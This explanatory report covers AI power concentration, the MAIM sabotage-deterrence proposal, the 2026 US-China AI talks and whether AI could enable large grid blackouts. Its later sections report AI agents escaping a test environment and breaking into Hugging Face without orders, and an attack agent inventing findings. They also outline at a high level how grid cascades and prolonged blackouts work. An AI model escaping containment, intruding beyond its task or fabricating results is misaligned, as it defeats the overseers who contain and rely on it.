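The few people who direct a superintelligence could endanger their own country even if that country never dominated another. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won the race might not remain stable at home. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime".

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet officers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. A leader who could replace soldiers, police and clerks with obedient AI systems would no longer face such refusals. Democracies would lose a safeguard for their courts and elections, because a court depends on officials who obey its rulings. In China, where the Communist Party already commands the army and the judges, officials who delay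 or quietly ignore orders are among the few limits on the country's leader.

Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, worries that a company could reach this position first. The leading American developers are within months of each other, so a government that distrusts one model can check it with another. If one company pulled far ahead, the police and the armed forces might have to rely on its AI for protection from that AI. Its executives could train the AI to put their orders above the law. They could also keep the best model for themselves and use it to design weapons that threaten the US military.

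A company would start with serious weaknesses. Its data centres need electricity and land, its executives are subject to the law, and police can enter its buildings. It has no legal right to use force, so it would have to hide its preparations from employees, investors and the authorities. It would have the best chance if officials did not understand what it had built, and Segal thinks the leading laboratories already understand the technology better than regulators do.

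A government has fewer weaknesses of this kind. It already commands an army, and it can lawfully keep the project secret and prosecute employees who reveal it. Voters can remove it, but only if elections remain fair and voters learn what it has done. A company's power grab would alarm the state, whereas a president who misused a state system would control many of the agencies that ought to stop him. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader, Linch, wrote that partial or full nationalisation was more likely, with the executive deciding what the models were trained to value. Nationalisation would reduce the risk of a company overpowering the state, but it would give even more power to whoever controlled the executive.

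Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Independent inspectors would check that companies follow both rules.

The first rule would prevent a hidden monopoly, but it would also put dangerous models on the market sooner and let foreign laboratories distil them. A narrower version could give access only to a few competing companies and public bodies. The second rule should also bind governments, since an official could add a secret loyalty to a model too. It would be hard to apply because the law is often unclear. Two American courts disagreed in 2026 about whether the government could blacklist Anthropic, and a model told to obey the law would have had to choose between their rulings or wait. For orders to use force at home or to interfere with an election, it would usually be safer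 to design the model to wait for a court.

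## Can rival states deter one another or agree on limits?

If the United States were about to build superintelligence, the Chinese government would not trust American courts to restrain it. China could threaten the project, attack it, or seek an agreement whose terms it could verify. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage, and want to turn those threats into a stable arrangement called *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because neither would survive the other's retaliation.

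### How MAIM would work

Each state spies on its rivals' AI projects to detect any bid for sole control of superintelligence. It treats such a bid as a threat to its survival because the rival might succeed and dominate everyone else, or might lose control of its system and endanger everyone, including itself.

A state that detects a bid can respond in stages. It might start with a warning, then have hackers covertly sabotage a training run. If the project continued, the state could damage the equipment through a larger cyberattack and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supply for AI training among the possible targets. If every state expects this response, none should think a bid is worth making.

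Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the United States and China are already in this position without any treaty, because each could sabotage the other's projects. To make it less dangerous, they propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

MAIM depends on five conditions:

1. Spies or inspectors can recognise a bid before it succeeds.
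2. The rival can do serious damage to the facilities.
3. Both sides understand which activities would provoke an attack.
4. The rival has enough time to decide and act.
5. A state that abandons its bid, or never made one, can trust its rival not to attack anyway.

### An example with two states

Suppose states A and B each choose between restraint, meaning ordinary AI development, and a bid for sole control of superintelligent AI. These scores are invented for illustration. If both choose restraint, each scores 0. A successful bid gives the bidder 10 and the other state −10. If the other state sabotages the bid, the bidder scores −6 and the saboteur −2. If both bid, each scores −4 because the race is expensive and dangerous.

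Let *p* be the chance that a state spots a rival's bid and stops it in time. A state that bids against a restrained rival can then expect a score of 10(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 10 − 16*p*. When *p* is above 62.5%, this score is below zero, so bidding is worse than restraint.

Above 75%, restraint is better even if the rival bids. Between 62.5% and 75%, each state does best by matching the other, so distrust alone could start a race. Below 62.5%, each state does better by bidding regardless of what the other does. Both then score −4, although both would prefer 0.

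| Situation | Chance of spotting a bid | Chance of then stopping it | *p* | Expected score for a bid against restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible projects, long warning | 90% | 90% | 81% | −3.0 |
| Hidden progress | 50% | 90% | 45% | +2.8 |
| Short warning | 90% | 40% | 36% | +4.2 |

In this example, deterrence fails if either progress is hidden or the warning is short. Even excellent spying helps little if the government takes six months to reach a decision.

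False alarms are another danger. Suppose B suspects A of a secret bid that will succeed unless B attacks. B loses 2 by attacking, whether or not the suspicion is correct, and loses 10 by waiting if A really is bidding. B therefore does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a secret bid is above 20%, even if it thinks A is probably innocent. If the risk of war raised the loss from attacking to 5, that threshold would rise to 50%. Sabotage that loses the attacker little helps to deter real bids, but it also makes a mistaken attack more tempting.

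### What critics say, and the reply

Several researchers, including Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that real states could meet the five conditions. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the main criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Jason Ross Arnold objects that states can't observe each other's progress well and that a sudden jump in AI ability could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this makes conflict more likely, but they say the race to superintelligence creates this risk with or without MAIM. They add that frontier projects need huge data centres, which are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat. This makes them easier to find and hit, but a satellite image does not show whether the computers inside are serving customers or designing a superintelligence.

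Experts disagree about whether a slower race would ease the problem. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes both views. Sarah Kreps fears a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is, and thinks faster, more open progress could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, and states that believe they are in a race are unlikely to be open.

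Dispersed computing also weakens MAIM. Developers can split a training run among several sites, as Google did with its largest Gemini model in 2023, so an attacker might have to disable many buildings. The attacker must also act before training ends. After that, the owner can copy the weights elsewhere, so the model would survive a strike, though the owner could run fewer copies of it. Hendrycks and Khoja do not address dispersed computing directly, but they argue that the supply chain for AI chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. This would hurt a dispersed project too, but slowly.

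Another objection is that sabotage could start a war. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND call the threat "unilateral and coercive", and warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran by 2026.

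Rehman's group also argues that the threat may not deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having it sabotaged. In the two-state example, a sabotaged bid would then score 0 instead of −6, so bidding would be worthwhile unless sabotage was certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions. They add that a state could choose a less provocative kind of AI research instead of halting altogether. This last point is their best answer, because it gives the state something to lose. The other points explain how to slow a bid down, but not how to deter it.

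Wildeford and Delaney doubt that victims could reliably tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, since MAIM works by stopping a project, not by punishing an attacker. But they also want states to use early, limited sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far. A rival that blames a ruined training run on faulty equipment will miss that warning.

The last major objection concerns the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose at fully autonomous AI research, the "intelligence recursion" that could turn a small lead into a large one. David Abecassis argues that this stage might last only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that better monitoring would let states agree on earlier limits. Even with enough time, it would be hard to tell when a rival had crossed the line,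 because AI already does much of the work at the leading companies and an outside government would have to judge when the remaining human supervision had stopped mattering.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States could respond to a devastating cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how devastating the attack would have to be, and no such attack has taken down the power grid. But rivals may have held back for other reasons, so the example does not show that a vague threat would stop a state that saw superintelligence as essential to its survival.

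Protecting a project can also make deterrence harder. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, describes three ways to discourage an attack on an AI project: make it likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or offer the rival benefits for leaving the project alone. The first includes strengthening buildings and hiding facilities, which would undermine MAIM because it depends on projects being visible and vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, but tighter security also keeps out thieves and terrorists.

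### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hendrycks and Khoja say they use the nuclear parallel mainly to explain the idea. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, so a state whose missile submarines would survive one can wait. MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds. A state that waits may lose its only chance, which would push leaders to act hastily in a crisis.

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) examines the wider habit of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: who is in command, what safety means in each field, and the Manhattan Project framing itself.

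Gibbons finds the comparison between command of nuclear weapons and control of AI partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that eventually harms millions of people. Both cases show the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear policy has no close equivalent to releasing a powerful tool that the public can use and improve. She concludes that the US government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, which is a reason to be wary of a race.

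The comparison with nuclear weapons also makes arms control for AI look more achievable than it is. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, and special plants to produce them. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND and Perry World House collection that AI lies in an arms control "dead zone". Its civilian and military versions are often identical, so inspectors could not check the military side without seeing a country's commercial and defence secrets.

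### What could outsiders check?

An agreement might limit chips, electricity, training runs or military uses. Outsiders can check some of these now, but with large gaps.

| Subject of the limit | What outsiders can check today | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, shipments and large known data centres | Smuggled or undeclared chips |
| Power use | Large sites, from satellite images and grid connections | What the computers are doing |
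| Training runs | What developers disclose or let inspectors see | An undeclared run, or a false account of a declared one |
| Secret military use | Tenders, leaks and equipment on display | Software on classified networks, and how much a person decides |

Counting chips is the most practical starting point, because a large training run needs many of them. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might get 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 100,000 chips would finish a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's rules, in about 29 days, while 1,000 would take about eight years. A small hidden laboratory therefore could not train a very large model quickly.

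A moderate number of hidden chips could still be enough, though. Less than a sixth of the chips that Epoch AI estimates have been smuggled into China could complete the 29-day run if someone gathered them in one place. Any fixed limit would also weaken with time. If better methods keep halving the required computing power every eight months, in two years a developer could match today's result with an eighth of the computing power.

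Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having chips report their location and using AI to help inspect data centres. An AI inspector could in principle examine secret records and tell the rival only whether the operator had broken a limit. Both governments would first have to trust the inspector. Hendrycks and Khoja call the research on such methods early but promising. They think states will not rush to adopt these methods without strong pressure, which they expect the threat of sabotage to provide.

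Vaynman and Volpe would focus on making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards, such as separate hardware or watermarks that inspectors can verify. Companies could gain or lose access to valuable markets and government resources depending on whether they complied. This gives them a commercial reason to cooperate, which a treaty between governments might not. The proposal works less well for the most worrying case, in which an army secretly builds a system without the watermark.

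### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

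ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the deal in almost the same words. Both said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the White House uses that term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating limits on superintelligence as researchers define it.

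Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules, with China's talks with the United States as a useful addition.

An incident channel could be valuable because AI agents have already broken into systems without orders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. It also cites the investor Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an "incident" and who will answer at each end. A channel would help with the false alarms that make MAIM so risky, but only if officials believe what they hear over it.

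Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. In China's account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention military use.

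Even if Trump and Xi both promised to keep humans in charge of military AI, the promise may change very little. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether one person could approve a whole operation or would have to approve each strike. American commanders say that people made the final decisions in the Iran war, where Maven helped prepare thousands of targets, so that war would presumably have met the standard.

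On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and three days before the meeting there his administration had tightened its chip controls on China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

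The next formal dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they also discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place, and no result is known.

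### What existing rules require of armed forces

Trump and Xi's understanding is broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The earlier agreement is limited to a specific decision, so officers at least know what it covers, but it also came without inspections.

Wider international commitments go further but are not legally binding. More than 50 states, though not China, have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023. It calls on states to test their systems, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO members adopted similar principles in 2021. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. None of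 these texts requires states to let outsiders inspect their systems.

Binding AI laws mostly do not cover military AI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence.

Older law is stricter. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would break international law. China is a party, and the United States, which is not, conducts its own legal reviews. Each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only suggests targets counts as a weapon. The ban on attacking civilians applies whatever software an army uses, so the UN-backed mission could assess the Minab strike without settling what part AI had played.

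## Could attackers with AI black out an electric grid?

Russian hackers cut the power to parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and each time engineers restored it within hours. To cripple the United States, a blackout would have to affect hundreds of times as many people and last for days. Whether AI makes such an attack feasible depends on how grids fail and how much of the attackers' work AI can do.

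### How a grid stays in balance

Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much electricity as customers use at every moment, because a grid can store very little. Its large generators spin in step and set the frequency of the current, which is 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. The generators slow down and the frequency falls when customers use more than the stations produce, and the frequency rises when they use less. Operators forecast demand from minutes to days ahead and schedule spare capacity, as CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains. If the spare capacity runs out, automatic switches cut off some districts to keep the rest of the grid running.

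Operational technology monitors and controls the grid's physical equipment. Sensors report voltages and power flows to a control room, where staff send commands to breakers, the heavy switches that connect and disconnect lines. Protective relays automatically open a breaker when the current, voltage or frequency leaves its safe range. To open or close a breaker, a hacker needs access to the operational network and knowledge of how that utility's equipment behaves.

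Relays protect equipment by disconnecting it, which can overload the rest of the grid. Suppose three parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts and can safely carry 100. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, which is within their limit. If two fail, the third would have to carry 180, so its relay disconnects it and the area the lines supply loses power. Planners follow a rule called N-1, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any one of its N components. *Smart Grid Security* (2016) points out that attackers can defeat this protection by striking several components at once.

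Cascades also happen without attackers. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees while a software fault kept the control room's alarms silent, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The National Academies' *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) notes that public worry about such failures has tended to disappear once power returns. Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. According to AI CERTs, European grid operators found cascading faults and badly coordinated protection, but no sabotage. Most customers in both cases had power again within a day or two because the relays had protected the equipment from damage.

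A cyberattack on an electric grid can cause larger and longer power cuts during extreme weather. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) simulated a cyberattack on New York State's grid with and without a heatwave. Without a heatwave, operators had to cut off up to 253 megawatts of demand, and the cuts lasted five hours. With one, they had to cut off up to 722 megawatts, and the cuts lasted 11 hours.

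### What hackers have done so far

| Attack | Reach | Duration | Attribution | Known use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 230,000 people | Up to six hours | Russian military hackers | None |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv | About an hour | Russia | None |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in 2023 | American infrastructure networks, including energy | Years of access, no outage | China | None known |
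| Poland, December 2025 | Heat and power plants, wind and solar farms | No blackout | Russian services | Possibly, in one data-wiping program |
| Britain, July 2026 | One small power plant | Four days, no effect on wider supply | Iran-linked hackers | Unknown |

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid was the first documented attack on operational technology to cause a large blackout, according to *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026). The hackers struck three distribution companies at once and disconnected around 27 substations. Auburn University's *Powering Through Requires Securing the Grid* reports that the attack affected 230,000 people, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes it to a unit of the Russian military. According to BlueDot Impact, the hackers spent more than six months preparing inside the network, and the strike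 itself took 30 minutes. Ukrainian engineers then drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

A year later the hackers used more advanced tools and achieved less. According to Georgia Tech, their malware, Industroyer, could use the grid's own communication protocols to send commands to breakers. It cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Another component, meant to disable protective relays, failed because its makers had handled a protocol incorrectly.

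In February 2024, US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those networks in a crisis, though it has not caused an outage. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, told McDonnell that expanding the grid for AI was giving adversaries more to attack.

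The Polish attack hit wind and solar farms, as well as plants that supply heat to almost 500,000 customers, Newsday reported. Poland said the evidence linked the hackers directly to Russian services. The hackers got in through insecure internet-connected devices and damaged control units, but the power stayed on, according to *BREAKING NEWS*, a post that summarises an American government warning. Poland's national response team suspected that a language model had helped to write one of the data-wiping programs, which the hackers used against a manufacturing company.

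In July 2026 hackers shut down a small British power plant for four days. Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack* quotes a government source who called the plant "less than a rounding error compared to grid capacity". The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026) reported that the energy department confirmed an incident at a small generator and said the wider system was never at risk. After the story broke, officials briefed energy company chiefs on protecting their assets, according to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*. SecurityWeek notes that most accounts rely on a single newspaper and that official sources have said almost nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether the hackers used AI.

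Hackers also attacked dozens of American wastewater plants that summer. They changed the water pressure in some towns, but the disruption was limited, according to Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026).

### What a $100 billion blackout would require

GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, published the most direct analysis of the worst case in July 2026. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe asks what it would take to cause $100 billion in economic damage. He estimates that around 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week. This implies a cost per person of

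$100 billion ÷ (100 million people × 7 days) ≈ $143 a day.

This rate is about three-fifths of what the American economy produces per person per day, which is plausible for a blackout that stops most work. It is also roughly consistent with the 2003 blackout. If 50 million people lost power for a day on average, the rate gives a loss of about $7 billion, and official estimates ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

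Van der Merwe says the $100 billion blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The Ukrainian figures support this if disruption is measured as people affected multiplied by hours without power.

| | People | Hours | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 230,000 | 6 | 1.4 million |
| $100 billion scenario | 100 million | 168 | 16.8 billion |

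The second figure is about 12,000 times the first because the scenario affects about 430 times as many people and lasts 28 times as long. The true gap is probably larger, since many Ukrainians got power back in less than six hours.

However, a flat daily cost per person can understate the damage from a long outage or one in severe weather. A shop can make up one lost day of sales, but a hospital's generators may run out of fuel after several days. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas left more than ten million people without power, some of them for days. At $143 per person per day, the cost would have been less than $6 billion even if all of them had lost power for four days. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the storm's cost at $80 billion to $130 billion, which included burst pipes and other damage from the cold. An attack timed for such weather might therefore do $100 billion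 of damage while cutting power to far fewer than 100 million people.

A 2015 study by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge also estimated higher losses. In its scenario, 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C., lose power, and losses range from $243 billion to over $1 trillion, according to Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout*. Much of the difference arises because the study counts knock-on losses to the economy over five years. So $100 billion is a rough marker, and the size of blackout needed to reach it could vary severalfold.

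### Two routes to a week without power

Attackers could try to keep the power off by physically damaging large transformers and generators, which are built to order and take months or longer to replace. US government researchers showed that such damage is possible in a 2007 test, when they wrecked a generator by remote command. But they had switched off its protective equipment first, which a real attacker would have to do unnoticed. Operators also routinely cope with broken units by drawing on reserves, so attackers would need to damage enough equipment in one region to exhaust those reserves.

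The other route is to trigger a cascade and then prolong the blackout. Triggering a cascade may take fewer targets. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in the Lloyd's scenario, losing only 10% of the targeted generators caused a widespread blackout. But engineers can normally restart an undamaged grid within a day or two. They begin with stations that can start without outside power, then reconnect one area at a time, balancing supply and demand as they go. Attackers who wanted the blackout to last a week would have to keep disrupting the restart while thousands of people looked for them.

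Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, fears that AI could help attackers do this. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, he worries that adversaries will break in faster and may disable backup systems to delay recovery. Johansmeyer (2025) is more sceptical. He observes that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, and found no significant civil unrest in the blackouts he compared. His argument is strong for cascading failures, where engineers can undo most of the harm, but weaker for the loss of equipment that takes a year to replace.

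### Why coordination is the bottleneck

Van der Merwe concludes that attackers on either route are limited by their operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, not by any single narrow technical obstacle. The American grid has over 7,300 power plants and more than 600,000 miles of high-voltage lines, according to CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. CSIS considers this size and fragmentation a weakness because there is so much to defend. But an attacker planning a national blackout would also have to break into more companies, each with its own equipment and staff.

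The more sites attackers target, the harder it is to stay hidden. If the chance of discovery at each site is 3% during months of preparation, and the sites are independent, attackers at 100 sites have about a 5% chance of staying hidden at all of them. One discovery could prompt every other utility to look for the same intruder. Attackers could prepare more sites than they need, but that would increase the risk of getting caught. They also have to strike the sites at nearly the same moment, since operators can rebalance the grid between separate failures.

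The sites may not be independent, though. A flaw in equipment that many utilities share could give attackers access to dozens of sites at once, and the Polish attackers reached many small sites in one operation. The US government takes the danger from common suppliers seriously. On 26 August 2026 Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made electrical equipment and software that could enable sabotage, according to Rankiteo's *An AI cyberattack could turn off America's lights*.

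Solar panels and batteries are spreading generation across many small sites. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) argues that this can make the grid more resilient, because an attacker must disrupt far more sites to cause a blackout. This holds if the sites are controlled separately, but if one company's software manages thousands of them, a single intrusion could affect them all.

### The case for a $10 billion threshold

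AI developers use *capability thresholds* to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Van der Merwe thinks the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly measures aimed specifically at grid attacks. A model that let low-skilled attackers carry out such a complex attack would probably already pose worse dangers in other fields. A developer that waited for such a model would act too late. Top-tier states may be able to carry out the attack without AI, so it is unclear how much a better model would add to the risk from them.

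He suggests that $10 billion attacks may be a more useful threshold because they appear qualitatively easier. At $143 per person per day, a blackout would cost that much if it cut power to 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The 2003 blackout was roughly this large, so grids are known to fail this badly. A blackout of this size would still be about 1,200 times the disruption in Ukraine in 2015.

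*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a smaller blackout that may be closer to what skilled attackers could manage. In one of its models, a leading state-level team sabotages a large American utility, and about one million customers lose power. If each customer represents 2.5 people, the blackout would cost about $360 million a day and would have to last four weeks to cost $10 billion. Reaching even the lower threshold would therefore require either disabling several large utilities at once or causing damage that takes a long time to repair.

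### What the tests measure

A *cyber range* is a simulated network where testers can measure hacking ability without harming anyone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one that imitates a corporate network. Attacking it involves 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart used it in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

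| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Most severe kind of exploit, out of 41 browser-engine flaws | 0 | 20 on average for the most capable |

The last row comes from a separate test, ExploitBench, in which models try to turn known flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the performance shown in the right-hand column.

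AI systems have improved quickly on these tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said in February that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but could not yet carry them out on their own. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model had completed its simulated attack on a company. By July, the strongest closed models could usually complete the 32-step range.

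Breaching an office network is only the first stage of an attack on a grid. AISI also has a seven-step range that simulates an industrial control system. In results published in March 2026, the newest models completed between 1.2 and 1.4 steps on average, and three at best. Developers have released much stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do. But even a perfect score would show only that a model could attack one small simulated plant, whose equipment may have little in common with a real utility's.

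Neither range has active defenders, so setting off alarms carries no penalty. At a real utility, staff may notice an intruder, disconnect the affected machines and change the passwords. The National Cyber Security Centre found that current models are noisy, which would make them easier to notice. They also did badly at reverse engineering (working out how unfamiliar software functions) and at managing several processes at once, both of which an attack on many different utilities would need.

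### Do the newest models weaken the conclusion?

Better scores on the 32-step range do little to weaken GovAI's conclusion, because it doesn't depend on a single network being hard to hack. AI that can run and coordinate many operations at once would be more direct evidence against it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They got there by obtaining credentials and finding a previously unknown software flaw, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. These are some of the skills needed to black out a grid, and if agents can combine them by themselves, attackers may need fewer specialists.

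A grid attack would still be harder. The agents attacked a single company whose systems are software, which is well covered in models' training data. The victim disclosed the intrusion within days, while attackers on a grid would have to stay hidden for months at many sites. Mistakes would also be more serious. The Chinese group GTG-1002 had to check its AI agent's findings by hand because the agent invented some of them, and an agent that misjudged a substation could black out one town and reveal the whole plan.

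The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* argues that future AI able to carry out every stage of an attack on critical infrastructure could threaten harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and might be easier to acquire. Van der Merwe's arithmetic suggests that one successful attack on one utility would do far less harm than that. The comparison becomes more reasonable if the same system could repeat the attack at a hundred utilities before anyone responded.

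Van der Merwe's conclusion about the $100 billion attack still looks sound for late 2026. It would be much weaker if a model could complete several different industrial ranges at once, against active defenders, without setting off alarms. His case for watching the $10 billion level is now stronger, because attacks of that size need fewer sites and models are already good at the office-network stage.

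### States, criminals and accidents

States are the most capable attackers, but they have reasons to hold back. Paul Nakasone, former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, said in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that countries know the United States would respond to an attack and is "not going to respond necessarily only in cyberspace". Volt Typhoon has had access for a long time without causing an outage, which fits this view but could also fit a plan to wait for a war over Taiwan. If fear of retaliation restrains China, a better AI model would not change its decision much.

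That restraint is weakest in wartime. Russia attacked Ukraine's grid during a conflict, and hackers linked to Iran shut down the British plant after Britain let American forces use its bases against Iran. AI could add more to the danger in wartime, because a state that has already decided to attack would be limited mainly by skill and time. But such a state could also bomb power stations, as Russia has done in Ukraine, so the danger AI adds is limited to the harm hacking could do beyond what missiles can.

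Criminals usually want a ransom, and a national blackout would bring them far more attention than money. But they can cause serious disruption without meaning to. In 2021, after a ransomware attack on its office systems, the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline shut its pipeline for several days as a precaution and paid a $4.4 million ransom. AI that makes such attacks cheaper would probably cause more local disruptions at small utilities, which have little money for security, well before it caused a national blackout.

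Terrorists might want a blackout for its own sake. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that small non-state groups may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they fear retaliation less. These groups lack the means today, so AI could increase the risk from them proportionally more than the risk from other attackers. But they would need AI to supply nearly everything, including the months of patient coordination that van der Merwe considers the hardest part.

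Nakasone also said that a state that has broken into another country's critical systems might lose control of an AI agent and accidentally cause an outage. The experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a deliberate attack. The Hugging Face incident makes this easier to believe, because OpenAI had not told its agents to attack that company. If a country's grid failed while Chinese hackers were inside it, its government would have little reason to believe the outage was an accident.

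### When data centres disconnect themselves

AI also strains grids without any hacking, because the data centres that run it can suddenly disconnect. The lost demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage, just as losing a power station lowers them.

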